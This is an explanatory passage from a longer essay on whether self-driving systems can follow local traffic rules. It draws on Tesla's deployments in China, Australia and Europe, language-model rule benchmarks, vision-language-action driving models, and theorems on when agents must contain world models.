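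Tesla released the system in China that February. Within days a car blogger, Chen Zhen, received seven fines from one night's drive in Beijing. Shine's *One night in Beijing* lists violations including driving in bicycle lanes, crossing solid lines and going straight on from turn-only lanes. Electrek reported that other Chinese owners found the driving natural but saw the car break local rules, such as the ban on using bicycle lanes when turning.

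The system may have driven in bicycle lanes because it learned from American drivers. California law requires drivers to move into a bicycle lane before turning across it, so a network that copied careful Californians would do the same in Beijing, where drivers are fined for it. This doesn't explain the errors with solid lines and turning lanes, because American law has similar rules for those. In those cases, the system may have misread the markings.

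Tesla suspended the release after a month because of problems with regulatory approval, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Some owners evidently kept the software, since the agency reported in February 2026 that they were still sharing their fines, including some for running red lights. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted the drives that went well. Tesla again announced a launch in China in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that Tesla had built a data centre in Shanghai and was working with the Chinese company Baidu on maps. The data centre would help Tesla retrain the software on Chinese driving, whereas a map entry with a bus lane's hours would give the car the rule itself.

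Zheng (2026), in *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, provides a more systematic record from Queensland, where people drive on the left. A team at the University of Queensland used a Tesla every day and logged more than 500 events in which the driver had to step in or the car showed an important limitation. The team had to intervene on every trip. But Zheng does not list driving on the wrong side among the recurring faults, so the system seems to have coped with the most obvious difference from American roads.

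The car coped far worse with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools, where the team had to intervene more than 90% of the time. Once, it slowed down for a school zone in the evening, long after the school had closed, because it had registered the limit but ignored the hours. As on the Japanese back street, the right speed changes while the road stays the same, but here the rule is written on a sign.

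### Tesla in Europe

Tesla prepared more thoroughly for Europe. *Article 39*, the company's case to European regulators, reports that trained drivers manually drove almost 2 million miles there, including about 183,000 in the United Kingdom, to collect recordings for training and validation. It says that the network imitates good human driving and is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

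In 2025 Tesla tested the retrained system on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. None of the routes was in the training data. A test counted as failed if the safety driver had to take over. The car gave way to trams correctly in all 1,181 tests and passed 99.5% of school-zone tests. That result is very different from Queensland's, but the signs, the software and the people counting were also different. The car scored lowest on stop signs and on staying out of bus lanes, at about 93% each. So what it learned from European recordings carried over to new European streets, but less reliably where the law reserves a lane that the car could otherwise use.

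The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026. RDW requires the car to monitor whether the driver is watching the road and able to take the wheel, and warns that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that RDW ran more than 1,000 tests of its own, and that Tesla must report every month instead of every year. These conditions are sensible, but they mostly make sure that a person can correct the system and do not show that the system can apply the local law.

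Tesla Mag's *Avec possibilité de vote* (2026) reports that eleven other EU countries have since accepted the Dutch approval. Belgium first had the system driven for 5,000 km to see how it handled road features that differ from those in the Netherlands. EVWire mentions bicycle streets, where Belgium bans cars from overtaking cyclists.

In July a Belgian road-safety group, Johanna.be, tested the system over about 400 km and found that the car repeatedly tried to overtake on these streets. In one drive, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, it tried to pass the same cyclist four times, and the human driver stopped it each time. A slow cyclist on a clear road is familiar, and in most places the right response is to overtake with care. Of all the breaches abroad, this one best fits the prediction that a system will repeat an old action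 when only the rule is new. But the system may also have missed the sign at the start of the street, or its European recordings may have contained few such streets.

The group's findings on speed are harder to interpret. The car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h. The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports that the screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but it then often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. The system may have represented the number but misapplied the rule, by treating the sign as if it applied only to the next stretch of road, when a zone limit lasts until another sign ends it.

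Some of the speeding was also deliberate. Tesla asked regulators to let the car exceed the detected limit when the surrounding traffic does. To support the request, it examined 708 European samples in which the car had done so, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. Such a car follows local drivers, whose behavior in a 30 km/h zone may be quite different from what the law requires.

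A separate "speed offset" lets the driver choose a speed above the limit. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, argues that this breaches UN and EU rules and has called on governments to reject it (ETSC, 2026). Tesla lowered the maximum offset from 50% to 10% after talks with Germany, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

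The lower offset is the closest any of these deployed systems has come to being given a rule, because engineers can change such a cap without retraining the network. But its effect depends on the speed limit the system has registered. If the car registers a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, an offset of 10% still allows 55 km/h.

### People who drive abroad

A British driver who hires a car in France can learn which side to use from one sentence. Sweden switched its traffic from the left to the right overnight on 3 September 1967, after a long publicity campaign and with temporarily lower speed limits. Crashes fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, and later returned to their earlier trend. Swedish drivers made the switch without first watching hundreds of hours of right-hand traffic, though they already knew how to drive and had months of warning.

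This supports premise 3 better than the Japanese survey did, since the announcement must somehow have affected how people drove, and on the first morning they had no established traffic to copy. It doesn't show that they kept consulting the rule, because once traffic was flowing on the right, they could have just followed the car ahead for much of the journey.

Visitors also keep their old habit after being told the new rule. They are most likely to drift to the wrong side when they leave a petrol station or turn at a quiet junction, where they can't see which side other cars are using. Crash records are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they omit lapses that drivers quickly correct and seldom show how far visitors drove. A fair comparison would test the self-driving car and the visitor on the same empty, unmarked road after giving each the same one-sentence instruction.

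## Giving the car a rule in words

The planners that researchers moved between Boston and Singapore had no input for an instruction such as "keep left". A language model provides one, because engineers can add a rule to the text that the system reads. Adding the rule changes the situation *s* even if the street stays the same, so premise 2 no longer applies. The car must then work out what the rule requires in that situation and turn the answer into a path.

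### LLaDA: looking up the local law

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to give a car rules in words. Its system, LLaDA, takes a driving plan written in words and revises it to fit the local law. For example, a California driver's plan to turn right at a red light would need to change in New York City, where this is illegal unless a sign permits it.

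1. LLaDA receives the plan, the city's driving handbook, a description of the scene and a note of anything unusual, such as another driver honking.
2. The language model GPT-4 picks one or two keywords from the plan and the note.
3. A search finds the paragraphs of the handbook that contain those keywords.
4. GPT-4 reads these paragraphs with the original plan and writes a new plan, which is not to turn on red.

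This approach requires no retraining. When Li and colleagues reversed the trip, from New York to San Francisco, GPT-4 gave the opposite advice for the same plan: stop, give way to pedestrians, then turn unless a sign forbids it. However, the city's name changed along with the handbook, and GPT-4 may have already known both rules. Li and colleagues found that its instructions were inaccurate without the handbook, which suggests that the text mattered. Giving GPT-4 the San Francisco handbook labelled as New York's would have been a more direct test.

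The effect on driving was tiny. Li and colleagues trained a language-based planner on recordings from Singapore and tested it in Boston. Adding LLaDA's advice reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. This was an open-loop test, and differences this small could be chance. There may also have been little to gain, because the serious losses in the later cross-city study came in going from Boston to Singapore, which Li and colleagues did not test.

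LLaDA was too slow to control a moving car. It also gives advice only when someone asks, which is a problem on a Japanese back street, where nothing unusual happens to prompt a request.

### Rules that combine and rules that conflict

Turning right on red involves one rule, but drivers often have to apply several at once. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, tested 14 general-purpose models on such combinations. They split the driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries into single rules, paired rules that could apply in the same place at the same time, and built a simulated scene for each pair. The result was about 70,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-5 pro did best at every level:

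| What the question involves | GPT-5 pro's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rule | 86.9% |
| Two compatible rules about fixed things, such as signs | 83.7% |
| Two compatible rules about other road users | 72.1% |
| One compatible rule of each kind | 69.8% |
| Two rules that conflict | 44.2% |

With five rules in conflict, GPT-5 pro's accuracy fell to 34.8%, while guessing would score 25%. Thirty human drivers who answered a sample of the questions scored above 98%. Trouble reading the images explains little of the gap, since GPT-5 pro still got only 47.4% of the conflict questions right when a written description replaced the images. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

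A speed limit in fog shows what these questions demand. DriveCombo treats each speed rule as a range of permitted speeds. Suppose that a motorway has a minimum speed of 110 km/h, and that another rule sets a maximum of 30 km/h when visibility is below 50 metres:

> Minimum speed: 110 km/h and above
>
> Fog rule: 0 to 30 km/h
>
> Speeds that satisfy both: none

The rules conflict, so the right answer depends on which has priority. Ma and colleagues use a fixed order: pedestrian safety, emergency vehicles, officers at the scene, traffic lights, signs, road markings, right of way, defensive driving, and finally emergency exceptions. Fog is not on the list. If the fog rule counts as defensive driving and the minimum speed is on a sign, the sign takes priority, and the car should drive at 110 km/h in dense fog. Nobody would accept that, so somebody has to judge what type of rule the fog limit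 is before applying the order. Wittgenstein's point that a rule cannot supply its own interpretation also applies to rules about priority.

A car can get the speed limit wrong even when the ranges its rules permit are compatible. On a Japanese street with no centre line and a 40 km/h sign, the default rule permits 0 to 30 km/h and the sign permits 0 to 40. The sign replaces the default, so the legal limit is 40, but a car that looked for speeds satisfying both rules would stay within 30. The system needs information that the two ranges don't contain, namely that one rule replaces the other.

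Access to the rule books helped less than one might expect. On the conflict questions, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, scored 35.0%. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 36.8%, and adding five relevant passages from the rule books raised it to 40.9%. Training on DriveCombo's own questions then raised it to 60.2%. This counts somewhat against the idea that a model can use a rule as soon as it reads it, although the passages may not have included the order of priority, which the model learned indirectly from the training questions.

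The questions may also be unreliable. A language model wrote them, and three models, including GPT-5 pro, had to approve each question and its answer. But when GPT-5 pro later answered the conflict questions, it disagreed with the approved answer on more than half of them. It may recognise a correct answer more easily than it can find one, or it may have approved answers too readily. The human scores suggest that most of the answers are right.

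The commercial models also did worse on Japanese law, averaging 74% on single rules compared with 86% on American ones. *DriveQA* (2025), an earlier test of driving-licence knowledge, found that models knew the basic rules but struggled with numbers and complicated rights of way. A 30 km/h limit that applies only to certain Japanese roads is therefore not an easy rule for them.

### From images to a sentence and a path

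Answering a question correctly does not move a car. Vision-language-action models connect the two by putting a language model inside the driving system. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early version of Alpamayo, which works as follows:

1. An encoder turns images from several cameras into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process in the same way as words. The car's recent motion and any written instruction also become tokens.
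2. A vision-language model writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because of speed bumps ahead.
3. A second network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and turns them step by step into a series of accelerations and steering curves.
4. A simple model of how a car moves converts these controls into a path of 64 points, at ten points per second.

The action expert learns by flow matching, the method that the Parma planner used. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out the training. Let *a* be what the human driver did and ε a random starting value. The training program picks a time *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

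*z*_t = (1 − *t*) × ε + *t* × *a*.

The network receives *z*_t and has to predict *a* − ε, the direction from the random value to the human action. If *a* is 2 and ε is −1, then halfway through (*t* = 0.5) the mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is 3. Since *a* is a human action, the network is still learning to copy people at this stage of training. The language model similarly learns to explain by copying example explanations.

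At each layer, the action expert can use the language model's internal activity for the explanation, the images, the car's motion and the instruction. The path can therefore depend on the images without depending on the explanation.

AutoVLA, another model that researchers were still testing in October 2026, uses one network to write an explanation and plan the path. After the explanation, it outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, which together make up the path. Orion, one of the systems in Fail2Drive, has a separate planner that receives a single summary token from the language model instead of the written text.

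NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that predicted only paths. The version with explanations planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases and left the road 35% less often in closed-loop simulation. Alpamayo-R1 also produced a plan in 99 milliseconds, so the delay that ruled out LLaDA is no longer a general obstacle. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 32 billion adjustable numbers. The model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), lists the same two parts, a vision-language model and an action decoder. Use on public roads is at an earlier stage. CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks* reports that the Swedish company Einride will first run Alpamayo alongside its existing software without letting it control the truck, and plans a live road evaluation for late 2027.

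### Does the explanation steer the car?

NVIDIA's comparison shows that learning to explain can improve driving, but not that the car acts on its explanations. Writing them might only have taught the network to extract better information from the images. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the explanations of four trained models and leaving everything else the same.

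They first let a model write its explanation and plan a path. They then replaced the explanation with an edited one, had the model plan again, and measured the average distance between the two paths. Because any new wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase caused. Finally, they compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras:

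effect = (shift from the edit − shift from a paraphrase) / shift from blank cameras.

Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's explanation to give a different decision, for example "right" instead of "left", moved its path 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing the explanation did. Blanking the cameras moved the path 3.28 metres, so the effect of changing the decision was about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras (0.64 / 3.28). The table gives the effects of four edits, calculated from the published distances.

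| Edit to the explanation | AutoVLA | Orion | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Deny the decision, using a fixed template | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and Orion more than changing its meaning did, and replacing it with meaningless filler affected them more than most changes of meaning. Their explanations seem to work partly as a familiar step in the procedure, so leaving that step out disrupts the plan.

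With Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the explanation made no more difference than paraphrasing it, but all three changes of meaning moved the path. The effects are measured against blanking the cameras, which is a severe standard, and an effect of 19% moved the end of the path about 2 metres further than a paraphrase did, which could matter on a narrow street. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same design as R1, but after learning from examples it was also trained by trial and error. That probably strengthened the link between words and path, so a weak link may result from training and not from a fixed limit of such models.

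Checking whether a model's words match its path is a poor substitute for these edits. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of the 202 scenes where its explanation mentioned going left or right. But AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the sentence and the turn. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right.

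Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to erase the object named as the reason in a model's explanation. The new explanations no longer included the object, but the new paths did not always match those explanations.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, told 13 models in words that something in the scene was different, for example by asking what the car would have done if a green light had been red. The models answered these questions and planned paths for some of the altered scenes. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of ordinary driving plans (a correlation of −0.1). The best planner in ordinary scenes, UniDrive-VLA, was off by 0.68 metres on average, but by 2.90 metres when it had to plan for a change described in words. Some models kept their old path, some swerved wildly and some stopped whatever the change was.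 Software generated the correct paths for the altered scenes, because nobody can record what a driver would have done, so the exact distances are less reliable than the general pattern.

Training for driving also seems to have damaged some models' ability to reason in words. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, while Cosmos-Reason 2, which Chembu and colleagues use as its general-purpose counterpart, answered 70.6%. Random guessing would have scored about 46%, but answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong. Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo 1.5 several contradictory explanations in a single scene, and its path stayed the same. One scene doesn't overturn the average effect Manalu and colleagues found, but it shows that the words can sometimes have no influence.

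Removing the explanations has also given mixed results. In Seo and Joa's closed-loop test, Alpamayo 1.5 passed slightly fewer scenes and caused more collisions without them. Manalu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Song and colleagues trained models with and without written reasoning. The models still planned well without the reasoning, and even without images, but planned worse without the other text in the prompt. Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of planning and did not cause it.

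Their last result concerns text that the model writes. Such an explanation mostly repeats what the model could already get from the images, so ignoring it may do little harm. A new traffic rule would instead arrive in the prompt and add information that the images lack. Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, give some evidence that driving models use text in the prompt. They added a detector that reports traffic lights and signs to a language-based driving system in short written messages. In closed-loop simulation, this improved one system's driving by up to 14% and another's by up to 7%, and both committed fewer light and sign violations. However, the messages described the scene rather than giving a new rule, and the systems had already learned what to do at a red light.

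### Thirty-four signs, with and without the rules

Engineers can also give a planner the rule in a fixed format, which avoids the difficulties of language. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, wrote programs for the rules behind 34 Russian traffic signs. Each rule has an automatic checker that detects violations while the simulated car is driving. The scenes use real road layouts from Moscow and are designed to encourage violations. In some, the shortest route uses a road the car may not enter. A drive counts as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

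The researchers tested 17 planners on 5,800 scenes. Eight were standard planners without explicit access to the rules. The next eight were the same planners with added code that restricted their actions near a sign, for example by making them brake hard before a stop line. For the last, the researchers took PlanT 2.0, the planner that failed at the construction site without cones, and trained it further on successful drives. The table omits four variants of IDM, which scored about 9% without the code and 65% with it.

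| Planner | How it drives | Without the rules | With rules in code | After training on signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Hand-written program for following other cars | 7.2% | 76.9% | – |
| PPO | Learned by trial and error | 3.2% | 77.4% | – |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 2.9% | 80.0% | – |
| PlanT 2.0 | Learned by imitation | 5.9% | 67.3% | 72.3% |

The low scores in the third column are expected, because nobody had told these planners what the signs require. Comparing the third and fourth columns is more useful, and close to an ideal test of the argument about rules, because the two versions of each planner differ only in the added code. The versions with the rule scored far higher, even though they were not retrained. However, the code worked because engineers had written it for exactly these signs.

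The retrained PlanT receives each sign's type and the number on it as an entry in its list of objects. Another entry keeps the rule in force after the sign is out of sight. Tesla's car may have lacked something like this in the Belgian 30 km/h zones, where it recognised the signs but then often displayed 50.

Smirnova and colleagues checked that PlanT used this information by hiding what the signs were while leaving the blank plates in place. On the same 580 scenes, its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, and the share of drives in which it obeyed the sign fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. PlanT still obeyed every pedestrian crossing sign, because the road markings and pedestrians were enough to indicate what to do.

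Hiding the signs showed that PlanT's obedience depended on them, which satisfies the causal half of Quine's distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by one. But PlanT learned its responses from about 29,000 example drives, and it would probably need new examples to learn a thirty-fifth sign. In that respect it still resembles a creature of habit, though its habits now respond to symbols. Smirnova and colleagues did not test vision-language-action models. Nor did they test finding signs in camera images, because the planners received the signs as data.

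### Rule-following, or a habit of responding to text?

A defender of rules and representation can point out that every success here depended on giving the system the rule in a usable form. LLaDA changed its plan when it had the handbook, and the success rates of Smirnova's planners rose at least sevenfold when code enforced the signs. Kirsh thought reactive robots lacked this ability to take advice. On this reading, engineers have put back the representations of rules that end-to-end driving was supposed to make unnecessary.

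A sceptic can reply that a language model is also a network that learned from examples, so it has only extended the old habits to a new kind of input. The sceptic can point out that DriveCombo's scores fall steeply when rules conflict, and that models gain more from practising similar questions than from reading the law. A model that had learned which answers usually go with which wordings might show the same pattern.

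The two readings are more compatible than they seem, because a network could learn from examples how to apply rules in general, and would then represent a new rule and follow it. So how the system acquired the ability doesn't settle the question. Testing the system on a rule that its training cannot have covered would help, but existing tests of stated rules use real traffic laws, which may already appear in the models' training data.

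An invented or reversed rule would avoid this problem. Researchers could tell a driving model that in this town a green light means stop and a red light means go, or that cars must give way to anything yellow, and then measure its driving in a simulator. As of December 2026, no experiment of this kind appears to have been published. The altered scenes in *CausalDriveBench* come closest, but they change a fact, such as the colour of the light, rather than the traffic rule.

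There is fair evidence so far that a language model can apply a single written rule to a plan in words, but only weak evidence that a vision-language-action model would turn an unfamiliar rule into a different path. If a model obeyed the reversed lights from the first junction, habit would be an unlikely explanation, because every habit it had learned would favour the opposite. If it drove through on green, the cause would be less clear. It might have failed to understand the rule, or it might have understood it and written a correct explanation that had too little influence on the path.

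## World models: what the theorems prove and what driving experiments show

If a new rule requires a car to brake at green, the car still has to cope with the traffic behind it, which may not expect it to stop. The rule determines which action is right, while a world model predicts the result of each action, like the term *P* in the formula for goal-directed rats. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used two theorems to try to establish when an agent must have such a model. The theorems seem to contradict Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model.

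The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses it for video generators, learned simulators and networks that predict observations and actions together. The paper adds that a world model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. The theorems concern probabilities, such as the chance that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result.

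### Adapting to a changed world

The first theorem is about agents that cope with change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe the surroundings as variables, some of which cause others. The agent observes some of these variables, makes one decision and receives a score. Somebody then changes the surroundings, for example by fixing one variable at a new value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must do well without retraining.

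Richens and Everitt prove that an agent's decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects the score if the agent makes the best possible decision after every such change and every random mixture of changes. This model includes which variables cause which and with what probabilities. If the agent's average score falls short of the best possible by up to δ, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

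The proof looks for the mixture of changes at which the best decision flips. Take an agent that controls an ice-warning sign and scores a point whenever the sign is right. The road ices over on 20% of nights, so the agent leaves the sign off. An experimenter then announces that on a randomly chosen share *q* of nights, somebody will make the road icy. The chance of ice becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2,

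which passes one half at *q* = 0.375. An observer who sees the agent switch the sign on at that point can work backwards to the 20%. If the experimenter also fixes the air temperature below zero, the switching point moves, and the new one reveals how likely ice is in a frost.

Apart from some finely balanced exceptions, the theorem holds under two main assumptions: the best decision depends on the surroundings, and the decision does not affect them, as the sign does not affect the ice. Driving breaks the second assumption because other road users react to what a car does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but they did not prove it.

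This theorem comes close to the case of the Japanese speed limit change, because the agent learns of a change and must act on it without new training. Whether it covers that case depends on how one describes the law. If the legal limit is a variable in the agent's surroundings, lowering it is the kind of change the theorem covers. If the limit is part of how the agent is scored, the theorem doesn't apply, because it excludes changes to the scoring. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with every change to every relevant variable, which no car does. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model.

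### Betting on whether a driver yields

The second theorem is about new goals in a world that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make these assumptions:

- The surroundings have a finite number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The probabilities do not change over time.
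- The agent accepts goals that consist of up to *n* steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. It has no randomness of its own.
- For each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability, with a limit on the error.

A car at a narrow bridge shows how the proof works. The car repeatedly meets oncoming drivers there and edges forward each time, and the other driver yields with probability *p* = 0.7. An experimenter who doesn't know *p* gives the car a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

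- Flash the headlights first, then have drivers yield at most *k* times in ten meetings.
- Sound the horn first, then have drivers yield more than *k* times in ten meetings.

In this example the signal has no effect on the drivers, so the car's first action is simply a bet. The chances follow from the binomial distribution:

| *k* | At most *k* yields (headlights) | More than *k* yields (horn) | Better bet |
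|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | Horn |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | Horn |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | Headlights |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | Headlights |

As the experimenter raises *k* from 0, a perfect agent switches from the horn to the headlights at *k* = 7. The experimenter divides 7 by the ten meetings and gets an estimate of 0.7 without looking inside the car.

An imperfect agent may switch at a different point. With δ = 0.4, it may choose the worse bet if that bet is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. At *k* = 7 the ratio is 38.3 / 61.7, or 62%, so the agent may still sound the horn and switch only at 8. At *k* = 6 the ratio is 54%, so it must sound the horn. The estimate is therefore 0.7 or 0.8. In general, for *N* meetings and an estimate *p̂*,

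|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − δ)) ).

Richens and colleagues state the bound in terms of the number of steps *n*. The opening signal is one step and each meeting adds two, so *n* = 2*N* + 1 and the bound becomes

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With *p* = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.16 for ten meetings and 0.016 for a thousand. So an agent that succeeds at longer goals must contain more accurate information.

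The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a driver does something dangerous in one meeting out of a thousand, then *p* = 0.001, and even with a thousand meetings the error can be as large as 0.0011. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard, even though such rare events matter a great deal for safety.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the fourth assumption, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

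Agents with only short-term goals need to know less. To get across the bridge at the next attempt, the car only has to know that edging forward is more likely to work than waiting. It would make the same choice whether *p* was 0.7 or 0.9, so we can't tell from its choices which value is right. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next step while its behaviour puts no limits on what the probabilities could be. Premise 1 could therefore still hold for routine driving, much of which consists of short corrections. A cloned policy such as PilotNet doesn't accept goals, and no carmaker trains cars to bet on how often other drivers will yield.

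Real cars also can't see everything, as the case of the pedestrian behind the van showed. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

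Cifuentes shows that simpler bets are also enough. If a perfect agent would rather bet on three yields in a row than on one refusal, but would rather bet on one refusal than on four yields in a row, then *p*³ ≥ 1 − *p* ≥ *p*⁴. These two choices alone put *p*, the probability of a yield, between about 0.68 and 0.72.

The second theorem assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, so it does not cover a change in the law that alters how drivers behave. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. An agent can achieve many goals by knowing that queues and red lights occur together, but if somebody changes the timing of the lights, it also needs to know that the lights cause the queues.

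### What the proofs recover

Both proofs recover information from behaviour, but they don't show that the agent has a separate part that makes predictions. A car could pass the bridge test with a long table of answers, in which the entry for *k* = 6 is "horn" and the entry for *k* = 7 is "headlights". The experimenter could calculate 0.7 from this table, but the table doesn't contain that number and the car never uses it.

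So the theorems do not establish representation in the strict sense. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. Brooks could accept both theorems and still deny that a robot needs a central model. A table covering every possible goal would soon be too large for any computer, so a real network with such broad abilities would probably store the information more compactly. That is a reasonable guess about engineering, but neither theorem proves it.

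The second theorem also does not imply that an agent with a good world model will behave well, since the agent may predict accurately but plan badly. A car's failure in a new situation therefore does not show that it lacked a world model.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

Driving researchers build world models on purpose and use them in three main ways. One is as a simulator in which a policy can practise. The company comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance system openpilot, did this to deal with the small errors that accumulate after behaviour cloning. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained a video-generating network on 400,000 one-minute recordings, about 6,700 hours of driving. It works with a policy as follows:

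1. The world model receives two seconds of recorded driving, plus one second from later in the same recording.
2. The policy looks at the latest images and chooses an action.
3. A model of the vehicle works out where that action would put the car, and the world model generates what the camera would see from there.
4. The world model also predicts a path from the car's present position to where the human driver later was. The policy trains to match the actions that this path requires.
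5. The policy drives on from the generated image, and the cycle repeats.

If the policy drifts towards the kerb, its observations show the kerb getting closer, and it learns how to get back. The method resembles DAgger, with the world model in place of the human expert.

Goff and colleagues compared this policy with one that had only imitated recordings. They also trained a third policy in an older kind of simulator, which estimates the distance to each point in a recorded image and shifts the image to show the scene from a new position. They tested all three in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with simple computer graphics.

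| Test | Imitation only | Practice with shifted images | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles into a good position in its lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error compared with recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy that only imitated was closest to the human drivers in the open-loop comparison but failed most of the closed-loop tests. Practice solved the problem, but practice in the world model worked no better than practice with shifted images. All three policies had learned from real video, so the tests also included a change in appearance. Both policies that had practised coped with this change, so the result is not evidence that a world model helps with new situations.

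Both policies also worked on real roads. Over about two months, 500 openpilot users had the steering system switched on for 48% of the distance they drove with the older simulator's policy and 52% of the distance they drove with the world model's. These figures measure how much people used the system, not how safely it drove. The policies only steered, while a conventional program controlled the speed.

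In principle, a world model has one clear advantage over shifted images: it can learn from recordings how other drivers react. Shifted images show a frozen scene, so the driver in the next lane never reacts when the car swerves towards them. But using the later part of a recording to guide the world model can also distort what it shows. In one published example, a simulated traffic light turns green to match the recorded future. That does little harm to a policy that only steers, but it would be poor training for responding to red lights.

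In February 2026, Waymo announced a much larger simulator, the Waymo World Model. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and had already learned from a very large and varied collection of videos (Waymo 2026, *The Waymo World Model*). It generates both camera images and laser-scanner data, so Waymo's software receives the kinds of data it would get on the road.

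Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change what the car does, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users. Or they can describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. The model can also turn dashcam video into a simulation.

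This addresses the grand piano in the middle lane, because a car can encounter one in simulation before it encounters one on the road. But Waymo has not published a measurement of how much the simulator improves its driving. Such a simulator also does not solve the problem of a changed law. It could generate any number of Japanese back streets, but someone would still have to update the scoring program to treat 50 km/h as too fast there.

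### Predicting the next moment as an extra lesson

A world model can also help a network learn without generating any images. The planner LAW, which lost so much accuracy when researchers moved it from Boston to Singapore, is an example. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model*, describe how it trains. An encoder turns the current images into features *V*_t, and a decoder turns these into a planned path *W*_t. A third network receives both and predicts the features that the encoder will produce at the next moment. In the simplest version, training minimises the sum of two errors:

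(distance between the planned path and the human's path) + (distance between the predicted features and the actual next features).

The second error needs no labels, because the next images in the recording provide the target. To reduce it, the encoder has to capture information that helps predict the future, such as the speed of the car ahead. The researchers call the predictor a latent world model, because it predicts internal features instead of images. The planned path is an input to the prediction, so the planner chooses it without comparing the predicted results of different paths.

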